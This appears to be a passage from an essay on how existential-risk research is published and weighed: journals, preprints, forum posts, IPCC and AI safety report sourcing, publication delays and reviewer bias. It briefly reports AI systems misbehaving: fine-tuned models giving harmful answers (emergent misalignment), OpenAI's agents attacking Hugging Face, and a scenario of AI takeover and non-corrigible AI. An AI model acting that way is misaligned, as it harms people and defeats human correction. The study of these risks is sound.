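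These works have the same form as journal articles, with a title, named authors, an abstract and references, so other authors can cite them in the normal way. Authors writing in that form also have to say which earlier work they are building on, which Schwarz found missing in the paper on FDT. This favours writing a proper paper, putting it online and deciding separately whether to seek peer review, a position that several people in the LessWrong debate came close to, including some who disliked journals. Byrnes himself accepted that a preprint was a great choice in some cases, since it takes much less time than peer review.

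A piece can reach academics without being in academic form if someone respected vouches for it. In *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford told academics what research it wanted to see on how AI might cause a catastrophe. Its examples included Bostrom's 2014 book, a paper by Ngo and colleagues, and a 2022 piece that Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had published on forums. An economist or philosopher who followed that list would have read Cotra's piece without searching for it. The institute could do this for a handful of pieces that its staff already knew.

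Nobody seems to have published a study comparing how often academics cite forum posts with how often they cite papers on the same subject. Citation databases are built around journals and conferences, so a researcher would have to search reference lists for links to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and would still miss authors who took an idea from a post without citing it. Authors also tend to turn their better posts into papers, so a simple comparison would make the format look responsible for citations that were due to the strength of the idea. A fairer test would follow equally popular forum posts, only some of which later became preprints or journal submissions, and count the citations to every version.

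## Whether governments, journalists and the public give weight to peer review

Outside universities, readers of existential-risk research differ mainly in how much of it they can check. A government can hire specialists, call witnesses and, in a few countries, have its own staff test an AI model. A journalist can phone two or three independent experts before a deadline. A member of the public usually sees a headline and a few paragraphs, and can check little beyond who is speaking. Experiments suggest that most people do not know what a journal's name implies, although it should help the public most because they have the least other information to go on.

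### What the IPCC accepts

People on the EA Forum sometimes defend journal publication by saying that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, includes only peer-reviewed work in its reports. If that were true, and an institute studying catastrophic climate change published only reports, its work could not be included in the most important official assessment of its subject.

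In the procedures it last amended in October 2013, the IPCC (2013) tells authors to give priority to peer-reviewed literature if it is available. It also allows conference proceedings and reports from governments, companies and research institutions. It considers newspapers and magazines generally not valid as sources of scientific information, and it does not accept blogs, social networking sites, broadcasts or personal communications. Each chapter's authors must review the quality and validity of a source before using it. If the source is not publicly available, they must also send a copy to the IPCC's technical staff, so that reviewers of the draft can ask to see it. The same procedure applies to a paper that a journal is still reviewing.

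The IPCC's rule on sources depends on who issued a document and in what form, so an oil company's report qualifies more easily than a careful forum post. A CSER working paper on crop failures could go into an IPCC report, but the same text posted only on the EA Forum could not. If the author reissued the post as an institute report, the chapter team would have to judge it on its merits.

The forum's claim describes more accurately what IPCC authors are likely to do. They should prefer an article to a report that makes the same point, and anyone who cites the report has to do extra checking. IPCC authors are volunteers with a huge literature to read, so they have good reason to avoid that work.

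The IPCC's 2007 assessment is also a warning against relying on unchecked reports. One chapter stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date taken from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on an article in *New Scientist*. Experts and governments reviewed the drafts, but their comments did not get the date removed. The IPCC admitted the mistake in 2010.

### Sources in the International AI Safety Report

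The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025 (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). The UK government said that initiatives such as the IPCC had inspired the report's guiding principles.

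The international report on AI safety has a looser rule on sources than the IPCC. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* accepts that not all sources will be peer reviewed, because the field is moving fast, but asks the writers to cite only high-quality work and to acknowledge the limitations of the evidence. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) repeats the rule and adds criteria for quality. A good source makes an original contribution, deals properly with the existing literature, answers objections in good faith, explains its methods and their limits, and has been influential among scientists.

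Wolfgang Schwarz asked for much the same things when he refereed the paper on functional decision theory. A writer can apply most of these criteria to an institute's report as easily as to a journal article. The exception is influence, which an unknown group's first report cannot have had, however good it is.

Governments have another reason to look beyond journals. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and an AI governance group at Oxford brought experts together to discuss how countries could reach scientific agreement on AI's risks. In its account of the meeting, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that scientific rigour demands an emphasis on peer-reviewed research, but that this would exclude the most current information, which AI companies hold privately. Without the companies' own documents, an assessment would have little to report about the newest models, but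 relying on those documents would mean trusting the companies' claims.

In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mark commercial interests by putting an asterisk beside any reference that a for-profit AI company published, or more than half of whose authors work for one. The note explaining the asterisk defines no mark for work that has not been peer reviewed, so readers have to look for a journal or conference name in each entry.

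References 51 to 110 mostly concern how developers build and release AI systems. Of these 60, 17 name a journal, a conference or an academic book, and one of the 17 is a news story in *Nature*. Another 37 link to arXiv. The remaining six are reports and web pages. One of them is a blog post from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which the IPCC's rules would exclude because it is a blog post. Twelve of the 60 have an asterisk.

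This is a small, technical part of a long list, and chapters on biology or employment may well rely more on journals. Some of the preprints had also passed peer review. One audit of AI training data appears twice, as a preprint and as an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. METR's time-horizon study appears under its preprint title, although NeurIPS had accepted it.

The asterisk gives officials information that peer review would not, since a company's paper can pass review at a conference and still be in the company's interest. But a paper with exactly half its authors at an AI company gets no asterisk unless the company published it. A report by a non-profit that campaigns on AI doesn't get one either, although its staff may want a particular conclusion just as much. For example, the list has no asterisk beside the Future of Life Institute's index of companies' safety practices, although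 the institute has called for a pause in AI development.

The assessment itself gets most of the checking. External specialists read early drafts, and then a consolidated draft went to senior academics, industry and civil society groups, and an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The reviewers included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and GovAI. The panel gave only technical advice, and the writers decided what to change.

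The IPCC gives governments more power, because their representatives approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. It also publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Bengio and colleagues name their reviewers, but their account of the process does not mention releasing comments. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI staff commented on a draft, but not what they asked for.

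The writing group included staff from Epoch AI, GovAI, Apollo Research (which tests AI models for deception) and Forethought (a small research non-profit). Researchers at such organisations can evidently help write an official assessment without taking university posts or publishing mainly in journals.

### An article in *Science* and a scenario on a website

Formal rules cover official assessments, but ministers and legislators can read whatever they like. Two well-known texts on advanced AI reached them by opposite routes.

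"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors, among them Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. They urged AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* printed the article in its Policy Forum, a section for commentary on science and public policy. The article reported no new experiments, so referees could have judged only its reasoning and its use of existing evidence.

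The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on its own website in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote it with four co-authors. It describes, month by month, how AI systems might take over AI research during 2027, and it has two endings, in one of which AI kills nearly everyone. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they received comments from more than a hundred people beforehand, but none of those people could have stopped them from publishing it.

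The clearest evidence that a senior official read either text is for *AI 2027*, a self-published scenario. In May 2025, within two months of its release, the US vice-president, JD Vance, told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, who had interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, and worried that China would carry on. Nothing in that answer suggests that the scenario had changed his policy.

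No senior official seems to have made a comparable remark in public about the *Science* article. Its authors' prominence in government advice is not evidence that the article was influential. The UK chose Bengio to chair its report about six months before *Science* published the article, although he and his co-authors had already posted a preprint. Four of those co-authors (Hinton, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) are senior advisers to the report's 2026 edition. Governments wanted these researchers for their reputations, which rest on decades of peer-reviewed work in computer science, most of it not about existential risk.

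The two groups also overlap. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as an informal reviewer. Bengio recommended *AI 2027* in a comment displayed on its website, so readers who knew nothing about Kokotajlo could see that one of the world's most cited scientists thought the scenario worth reading.

*AI 2027* is a story with dates and a plot, which is easier to remember than a short policy article. It also came out a year later, when more politicians were paying attention to AI, and after Kokotajlo had become known for leaving OpenAI and criticising it in public. The comparison therefore doesn't show that self-publication works better. The two cases show only that a text can reach a government's most senior members without a journal, and that an author's standing can give them access to policymakers before a journal has accepted anything.

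### What journalists do with preprints

Leading journals help authors reach the press in a way that has little to do with checking their work. *Science* and *Nature* send reporters embargoed copies of forthcoming papers so that newspapers can prepare stories for the day of publication. An independent institute has to find its own reporters. The AI Futures Project did, and a *New York Times* reporter wrote about *AI 2027* when it came out, but few small organisations have such contacts.

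The best evidence on how journalists treat unreviewed work comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty in an Age of COVID-19* (2021), Alice Fleerackers and colleagues examined online news stories about preprints from the pandemic's early months. About half of the stories described the study in a way that stressed uncertainty, such as by calling it preliminary or unreviewed. Journalists were much more likely to call a study "research" than a preprint.

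Fleerackers and another group of colleagues later interviewed 19 health and science journalists for *Science in Motion* (2022). The journalists said they treated unreviewed studies with extra scepticism, but many felt they lacked the time or expertise to vet them properly. Journalists who agreed to talk about preprints were probably more careful than most. Their caution also came from medicine, where a wrong story about a treatment can hurt readers within days. Reporters who cover AI see preprints all the time and may no longer think it worth mentioning that they are unreviewed.

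### What the public makes of the label

*Caution, Preprint!* (2022), by Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Simone Dohle, reports five studies in Germany and the United States on whether readers trust a finding less when they learn that it has not been peer reviewed. In the first two, people without scientific training found results from preprints just as credible as results from peer-reviewed articles. The researchers then added a short explanation of peer review, which said that preprints had not been through it, and participants who read it rated the preprints as less credible.

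In April 2021, Chelsea Ratcliff and colleagues showed American adults a news article about preliminary research on a COVID-19 vaccine, varying whether it described the study as a preprint and whether it hedged the scientific claims. *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain* (2023) reports that describing the study as a preprint made no difference to participants' attitudes or trust. In their written answers, participants showed a limited understanding of what a preprint was.

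The two results are consistent, since people seem to care whether specialists have checked a study, but few understand "preprint" to mean that nobody has. A journalist who writes that a forecast of AI catastrophe comes from a preprint therefore warns very few readers. Adding that no independent expert had to approve it before publication would probably warn more of them.

Ratcliff and colleagues also found that participants who read hedged claims trusted the scientists and the reporting less. Honest authors writing about existential risk have to hedge almost everything. The public may therefore trust them less for admitting uncertainty, while overlooking a lack of peer review.

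Neither experiment was about existential risk. Most people have no strong opinion about a psychology result, but many already have one about whether AI will destroy humanity, and those opinions could influence them more than any label. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers respond differently to the same argument about extinction when it is presented as a journal article rather than an institute's report.

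### How researchers judge unreviewed work

Officials and journalists often ask academics whether to believe a preprint, so academics' habits affect what everyone else hears. Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020), in *Credibility of preprints*, surveyed 3,759 researchers from many disciplines. According to a later literature review, *The use and acceptability of preprints in health and social care settings*, about 70% of the respondents were slightly to strongly favourable towards preprints, 15% were opposed and 15% were neutral, and views varied by discipline and career stage.

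The respondents rated open data and materials and independent verification of the author's claims as the most useful signs of a credible preprint, and information about the author and other people's views of the paper as less important. Soderberg and colleagues noted that in early 2020 very few preprint sites displayed any of the most important signs. Soderberg and both colleagues work or worked at the Center for Open Science, which runs a preprint service and campaigns for open data, so researchers who share those aims may have been more likely to respond.

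Later respondents were more worried about press coverage. For *To Preprint or Not to Preprint* (2024), Rong Ni and Ludo Waltman surveyed researchers worldwide who had published papers in 2021 or 2022. Those in the life and health sciences were especially concerned about the low reliability of preprints and about media coverage before peer review.

Researchers' stated views on authors' names also differ from their behavior. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers the same economics paper, written by a Nobel laureate and an early-career researcher, and varied which author's name, if any, they saw. Among the 534 reviewers who responded, 23% recommended rejection when they saw only the laureate's name, 48% when they saw no name, and 65% when they saw only the early-career researcher's. Officials with ten minutes to read a summary are probably at least as easily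 swayed as these specialists, who had the full paper.

### Substitutes for a journal's name

An author who publishes without a journal has to give readers some other reason to believe the work. Reputation is the most flexible, because it carries over to the author's later work, and it can be earned outside universities. In 2021 Kokotajlo posted a forecast of AI progress on LessWrong. Many readers thought it had held up well, which helped persuade people to take *AI 2027* seriously. But it takes years to find out whether a forecast was good, and readers tend to forget people whose forecasts failed.

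An institution's name similarly lends credibility to junior staff. FHI's researchers could put Oxford's name on their reports, but they had to follow Oxford's rules. The governance team that left to become GovAI gave up the university's name, but by then it had its own track record. A new organisation with no university affiliation has neither, and a cautious official may wonder who funds it.

A report can offer public data from the start, as METR did for its time horizons. Researchers in the 2020 survey also said they valued this kind of evidence most. But it suits experiments and statistics much better than arguments about the distant future, which may have no data to release. Work on engineered pandemics may also have to leave out details that could help someone cause one.

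Outside reviewers who sign their comments can help with arguments as well as data. A government official who cannot assess a report on AI may recognise one of the reviewers, or can phone them. A small organisation can pay for reviews, but well-known experts have little reason to spend days on a stranger's report, and a list of little-known reviewers will reassure few readers. When Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of MIRI's papers, it kept most reviewers' names secret, so readers had to trust that it had chosen well.

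A new group with a purely conceptual argument is therefore in the weakest position, because it has no reputation, institutional name or data and may struggle to recruit well-known reviewers. Many philosophy journals hide the author's name from reviewers, which removes the handicap that Huber and colleagues measured, so a journal acceptance may be the only strong signal such a group can earn quickly. Officials who compile assessments will know what the acceptance means, but most newspaper readers will need a brief explanation.

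## How long publication takes and when the delay matters

The wait for a journal's acceptance, and for the signal it provides, depends heavily on the field. A biologist writing about engineered pandemics can often expect acceptance within a year, while an economist writing about the same pandemics may wait more than two.

### Times by field

The most complete figures come from economics. *Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2021) compares the submission, acceptance and publication dates of articles in leading journals. The table gives the paper's averages for 2020 and, for machine learning, the NeurIPS 2021 timetable.

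| Venue | Submission to acceptance | Submission to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Five leading economics journals | 26 months | 34 months |
| Three political science and psychology journals | 14 months | 23 months |
| *Nature* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* | 7 months | 9 months |
| NeurIPS | 4 months | about 6 months |

The median economics article took longer to be accepted than about 97% of the articles in the two science journals. Acceptance in economics had not become faster since 2012–13, when it took 25 months on average, and the slowest tenth of articles had become slower.

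Editors and reviewers cause only part of this delay. Hadavand and colleagues had detailed records for 241 articles from three of the economics journals. Articles near the middle of the range for speed spent about 10 months with the journal and 10 with their authors for revision. The slowest tenth spent 18 months with the journal and 26 with their authors. More than half of all authors took over six months to return their first revision. A few journals now offer quicker procedures, but none of these can prevent a long delay if an author takes a year to revise.

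The study was itself slow to publish. It came out as a working paper in August 2021 and in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2024, and its main claim weakened in between. According to the 2021 abstract, articles whose authors spent longer on revisions had less scholarly impact. In the abstract of the published version, *Publishing Economics* (2024), the claim is only that the delays are unrelated to greater scholarly attention. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because nobody had randomly assigned papers to long or short revisions. Whether the reviewers or the authors prompted the change, anyone who relied on the working paper had the stronger claim for more than two years.

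For philosophy, the available figures mostly cover individual stages of publication. PJIP (2024), a project that collects statistics on philosophy journals, reports that in 2023 the average journal took 14 days to reject a paper without review, 95 days to complete an external review, and 91 days to publish a paper after accepting it. Reviewers accepted 44% of invitations and completed reviews for 38% of them, so an editor who wants two reports has to ask about five people, and probably more for a paper on both ethics and virology.

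A paper that needs major revisions takes roughly ten months to publish in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS). In 2024, such papers waited 78 days for that verdict, and accepted papers waited 39 days for acceptance. The estimate assumes that the author spends three months revising and that publication then takes 91 days, the average at PJIP.

Other philosophy journals are slower, though it is hard to say by how much. Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) highlights that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted one of the 403 papers it received in the first half of 2025. The final acceptance rate could be higher, because 108 papers were still awaiting a decision and nine had gone back for revision. The journal's average of 77 days for a rejection with comments similarly leaves out the papers still waiting on 1 July, which include the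 slowest ones.

Authors report much longer waits. According to APA Journal Surveys' *Journal of Philosophy*, they have reported an average wait of 7.7 months for a response from the same journal since 2009. But people with memorable experiences, good or bad, are probably more likely to fill in the survey. Of these authors, 13% said their first verdict was an outright acceptance, compared with one in 265 of the papers the journal decided on in 2025. For *Philosophical Studies*, which published the special issue on AI safety, authors reported an average review time of 3.7 months in PJIP's *Results of the APA's Journal Surveys Project (2019-2023)*.

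### Why rejections multiply the wait

All of these times start when the author submits to a particular journal. Many papers have already been submitted to other journals by then, and since authors may submit to only one journal at a time, the waits add up.

Suppose each journal takes *t* months to decide and accepts the paper with probability *p*. The author waits *t* months for the first answer, and with probability 1 − *p* has to start again from the same position. The expected total wait *W* is therefore

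*W* = *t* + (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives *W* = *t*/*p*.

In 2024, BJPS took an average of 42 days to reach a decision and accepted 10% of submissions. An author who submitted a paper to one journal after another, each with the same decision time and acceptance rate, would wait 42/0.10 = 420 days on average, or about 14 months, for an acceptance. About 35% of such authors would still have no acceptance after 14 months, since the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.9¹⁰. Revising the paper between submissions would add to the wait.

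The ban on simultaneous submission accounts for most of this delay. If the author could send the paper to five such journals at once, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the expected wait would fall to about 100 days. But journals have a good reason for the ban, since without it reviewers would have up to five times as much to read.

In practice *p* varies between papers and between journals. If half of all papers have a 25% chance at each journal and the other half a 5% chance, the average wait is 12*t*, because the first half wait 4*t* and the second half 20*t*. Calculating the wait from the average chance of 15% would give only 6.7*t*. A paper on an unfamiliar subject may have the lower chance without being any worse than the others. But authors usually start with the most selective journals and work down, so their chances improve as they go.

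Submitting to the top philosophy journals first takes time and rarely succeeds. PJIP gives acceptance rates of 1.5% for *Ethics*, 2.2% for *The Philosophical Review* and 3.3% for *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, so an average paper has about a 7% chance of being accepted by one of the three. If all three send it to reviewers and take the average time, the decisions take more than nine months in total. That is a large share of the time a philosopher on a two-year contract has to earn the next job. Hadavand and colleagues make the same complaint for young economists, whose tenure decisions may come while their best work is still with a journal.

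The expected wait is no shorter in machine learning. NeurIPS accepted about 26% of submissions in 2021, so at four months per decision, the expected wait is about 15 months. The field's advantage is that colleagues can usually read the paper in the meantime.

### When a late result is worth less

Whether the delay matters depends on how fast the paper's subject changes. If a measured AI capability doubles every *D* months, then after a delay of *L* months the newest systems score 2^(*L*/*D*) times as high as the ones in the paper. An example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts the time horizon's doubling time at roughly four months. Anthropic sells the models in question, but the UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), got a similar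 4.2 months using METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80% of the time. The table also shows the seven-month doubling time from METR's original paper.

| Delay (*L*) | Times behind if *D* = 4 months | Times behind if *D* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 18 months | 23 | 5.9 |

METR's paper is a real example of the nine-month row. The conference took place nine months after the preprint, and time horizons had grown about sixfold by then. Someone who waited for the reviewed version would have read an accurate account of models that newer ones had far surpassed.

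The formula applies only to a quantity that grows steadily, and a model that can handle tasks 23 times as long is not necessarily 23 times as useful or as dangerous. It also treats successes and failures alike, although a paper reporting that a model lacks a dangerous ability goes out of date faster than one reporting that it has one. If testers find that a model can help someone break into a computer network, later models can probably do so too, so the finding remains useful as a minimum. If the model fails the test, a reader 18 months later can conclude very little about its successors.

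Some results lose their value as soon as a deadline passes. A company that has to decide on Friday whether to release a model cannot use a safety evaluation that comes out the following Monday, and legislators cannot use a study that appears after the vote.

A publication delay doesn't affect whether a philosophical argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but premises that include estimates can become outdated. Carlsmith, for example, kept the six steps of his argument about power-seeking AI but more than doubled the probability he got from them.

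### Four publication histories

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill released "The Case for Strong Longtermism" as a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2019. Strong longtermism is roughly the view that, in the most important decisions people face today, the best options overall are those that are best for the far future. They revised the paper in 2021 and published the final version in 2025 as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press book that Greaves co-edited.

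The six-year delay did little harm to the argument or its reach. Other philosophers cited and criticised the working paper throughout, and Christian Tarsney's article on a leading objection, that the far future is too hard to predict, came out in *Synthese* two years before the chapter. The delay did leave several versions in circulation. The 2019 version contained a remark that, when evaluating actions, people can often begin by ignoring effects in the first hundred or even thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill dropped it in 2021, but critics kept quoting it. Greaves and MacAskill also had secure careers by then, whereas a newly qualified philosopher could not have waited six years for a publication.

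The other three histories concern evidence. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 about when AI would outperform people. The preprint came out in May 2017, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the article in 2018. Katja Grace, who has led all of AI Impacts' surveys, recalls in the group's *FAQ* about them that the paper was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017. It was therefore widely discussed before the journal published it.

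The two-year gap between the survey answers and the journal article mattered little, because opinion was barely changing. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2061. The survey defines this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. By 2022 the date had moved to 2059.

Jan Betley and colleagues released their work on emergent misalignment more quickly. They further trained language models on code with hidden security flaws and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's GPT-4o did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. They posted the preprint in February 2025, presented the paper at ICML in July, and published a version in *Nature* in January 2026. Other researchers, including a team at OpenAI, had released follow-up experiments by June 2025, before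 either reviewed version appeared. The later *Nature* article reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases, but its eleven-month delay mostly affected readers who learn about AI from *Nature*.

The longest delay before results were released in any form came from AI Impacts, and journals do not seem to have caused it. For the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October and posted the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, on 5 January 2024. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* later published the study, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several colleagues. Researchers answered the next round in December 2024, and the results came out 21 months later, in September 2026.

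AI Impacts does not appear to have explained the delay. When a reader asked for newer surveys in the EA Forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace replied at the end of July that the 2024 results should be out soon. The AI Impacts blog still listed them as "coming soon" three months later. The analysts had to discard more than 400 of the 2,052 responses, many from people they had invited by mistake, but this is unlikely to have taken a year and a half. AI Impacts could have posted a preprint whenever one was ready, as it had before, so the delay was probably in the group's own work. Small organisations have few people to spare when a project stalls, and no editor sets them a deadline.

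Opinion had probably moved by the time the results appeared. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the median date for high-level machine intelligence as 2047 in the 2023 round and 2042 in the 2024 round, a shift of five years in 14 months. If the trend had continued for another 21 months, the date would have been around 2034 by the time the 2042 figure became public. This extrapolation is crude, and the wording of the question matters more than the delay. The 2024 answer was 2098 when the question was about machines doing every occupation instead of every task.

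The median respondent in 2024 gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, up from 5% a year earlier. The Czech site SMARTmania presented the survey alongside interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Portfolio remarks that the age of the data does not reduce its importance. That is right when the survey is used as evidence that many researchers were worried well before the attack, but it cannot show how many are worried now.

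### Releasing first and reviewing later

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. By the formula, a three-month delay puts a measurement behind by a factor of 1.7, which is inconvenient but much less than three years' worth of change. However, his three-month figure applies to a paper accepted on the first attempt. If a quarter of submissions succeed, the expected wait is a year and the factor is 8.

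Peer review need not keep urgent results from other specialists, at least in machine learning, where researchers post a preprint, colleagues read it the same week, and a conference reviews it later. METR and Betley both did this. Posting early works less well in philosophy, where many journals hide the author's name from reviewers. A reviewer can find out who wrote a posted draft with one search, so an unknown philosopher who posts early may lose the protection that makes journals attractive.

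Preprints also don't shorten the time it takes to produce a paper. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects transformative AI within two years may feel there is no time to spend writing. A forum post is quicker to write but gives a less complete account. Company researchers may also have to wait before they can post anything. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look.

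Readers who need reviewed work still get it late. Hadavand and colleagues point out that working papers lack the standing of journal articles with university administrators and the media, and that there are now so many that economists struggle to find the important ones. An official willing to use a preprint gets the result months earlier but has to judge it without the reviewers' help.

Errors can also circulate until somebody checks the work. MIRI's paper on asymptotic convergence was already online when Open Philanthropy's reviewer found the gaps in its proof. Anyone who built on the theorem before then had no warning that the proof was incomplete.

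## How each route shapes what gets researched

Editors, funders and forum readers influence which papers researchers write, because those who expect rejection or no readers often choose another subject. Unwritten papers leave no record, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who wrote their papers anyway and described what happened.

### What editors and reviewers prefer

An editor can desk-reject a good paper because it falls outside the journal's scope, and much existential-risk research falls between journals' scopes. Suppose a paper compares engineered pandemics with nuclear war and asks how much a government should spend on preventing each. Its mix of virology and ethics puts it outside the scope of journals in either field. The author could split it into two papers that each fit a discipline, but neither would contain the comparison.

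Reviewers also expect the kind of evidence their discipline normally uses. In most sciences that means data, which favours risks that have been observed or have happened before. Astronomers can count asteroids and epidemiologists can study past pandemics, but nobody has observed a superhuman AI taking over. Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that the biggest risks do not suit "plug-and-play scientific research methodologies". He worried that any new money would go mostly to minor risks that an established discipline could study in its usual way, at the expense of machine superintelligence, totalitarianism and future synthetic biology.

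Reviewers also prefer the literature they know. Jakub Growiec, a growth economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics who now works on advanced AI, complained in a forum comment: "Reviewers hate unfamiliar setups, journal editors prefer to play it safe". He finds small modifications of established models much easier to publish.

Authors know these preferences and often drop work before submitting it. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced 221 survey experiments that one American programme had run for researchers, including unpublished ones. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found no effect, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Much of the loss therefore happened before an editor was involved.

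### Evidence of a bias against novelty

Studies of science in general suggest that unusual work has a harder time gaining recognition. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, measured a paper's novelty by whether its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Among papers published in 2001, the highly novel ones tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors and to receive few citations at first. In the long run they were more likely than other papers to become highly cited, and their citations came from a wider range of fields. A paper on existential risk that cites virologists alongside ethicists would probably count as novel on this measure.

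Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 150 medical research grant proposals among 142 expert evaluators, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise, so finding a better-matched specialist would not necessarily have helped an unusual applicant.

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. On average, papers that editors desk-rejected went on to collect fewer citations than papers they sent to reviewers, which suggests the editors were right more often than not. But the journals rejected all 14 of the manuscripts that later became the most cited, including 12 that editors desk-rejected.

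Some caution about novelty is reasonable, since many new ideas are wrong. Wang and colleagues also found that citations varied more among novel papers than among others, so an editor takes a risk by accepting one. The three studies mainly covered biomedicine or science as a whole, and a field with few journals of its own might handle novel work better or worse.

### Growiec's seven desk rejections

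Growiec and Klaus Prettner, an economist at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, posted *The Economics of p(doom)* as a preprint on 10 March 2025. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Growiec and Prettner describe what could happen to people and to economic growth if transformative AI (AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) arrives, consider whether humanity would be better off without it, and estimate what society should be willing to pay to avoid the risk. In the abstract, they conclude that current work on AI safety is "vastly insufficient".

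In his slides for a seminar, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec 2026), Growiec lays the scenarios out as a tree with four probabilities:

- *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives.
- *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over.
- *p*₃ is the chance that an AI that has taken over has goals that conflict with human welfare.
- *p*₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals is not corrigible, meaning that people cannot correct it, and so leads to disaster later.

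The probability of doom is then

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

The formula gives about 19% if all four chances are 50%, and about 0.2% if all four are 10%. Growiec's slides also list well-known researchers' guesses for p(doom), from roughly 0% for Yann LeCun to roughly 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Yoshua Bengio at about 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%.

According to Growiec, audiences at conferences and seminars received the paper well, but journals desk-rejected it seven times. The only decision he quotes is from *Futures*, an interdisciplinary journal about the future, whose editors called the results potentially interesting but said that the topic "falls outside of the scope of this journal". That is odd, because *Futures* published at least two articles in 2018 on how to classify catastrophes that threaten humanity. Perhaps the editors' real objection was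 to the formal economics, or perhaps their policy had changed.

Seven desk rejections are not strong evidence of prejudice by themselves. If seven selective journals each desk-reject 80% of submissions, about one paper in five would be desk-rejected by all seven (0.8⁷ is 21%). If they each desk-reject half, fewer than one in a hundred would be. Growiec does not name the other six journals, so it is hard to tell which rejection rate is closer to theirs.

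An eighth attempt got as far as reviewers, who recommended rejection. One report was only four sentences long. The referees made these objections:

- **The probabilities have no basis.** Referee 1 called them highly subjective and without empirical support, and Referee 2 also found too little factual support. Growiec answered that they are subjective by design, since measuring them would require past cases in which humanity lost control of a superhuman AI and died out. He added that the main argument does not depend on particular values, because in most circumstances even a very small chance of extinction justifies more spending on prevention.
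- **The definitions are too abstract.** Referee 1 wanted "actionable technical or institutional implementation pathways" for alignment and corrigibility. Growiec replied that nobody has solved alignment, so no such pathways exist.
- **A takeover might not be permanent.** Referee 1 thought it too absolute to assume that humanity could never regain control. Growiec answered with a joke about film heroes who defeat the machines.

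One way to tell whether a referee objects to a paper's topic or its method is to ask whether a revision could meet the objection without changing the subject. No such revision could have met the scope objection from *Futures*. A referee who insisted on empirical support would have to reject every paper about an unprecedented event, though the demand sounds like a point about method. A referee could reasonably ask for something weaker, such as proof that the conclusion holds across a wide range of probabilities, and Growiec says that it does. His answer supports the claim that society should spend more better than the claim that it spends vastly too little, since the right amount presumably depends on how likely the disaster is.

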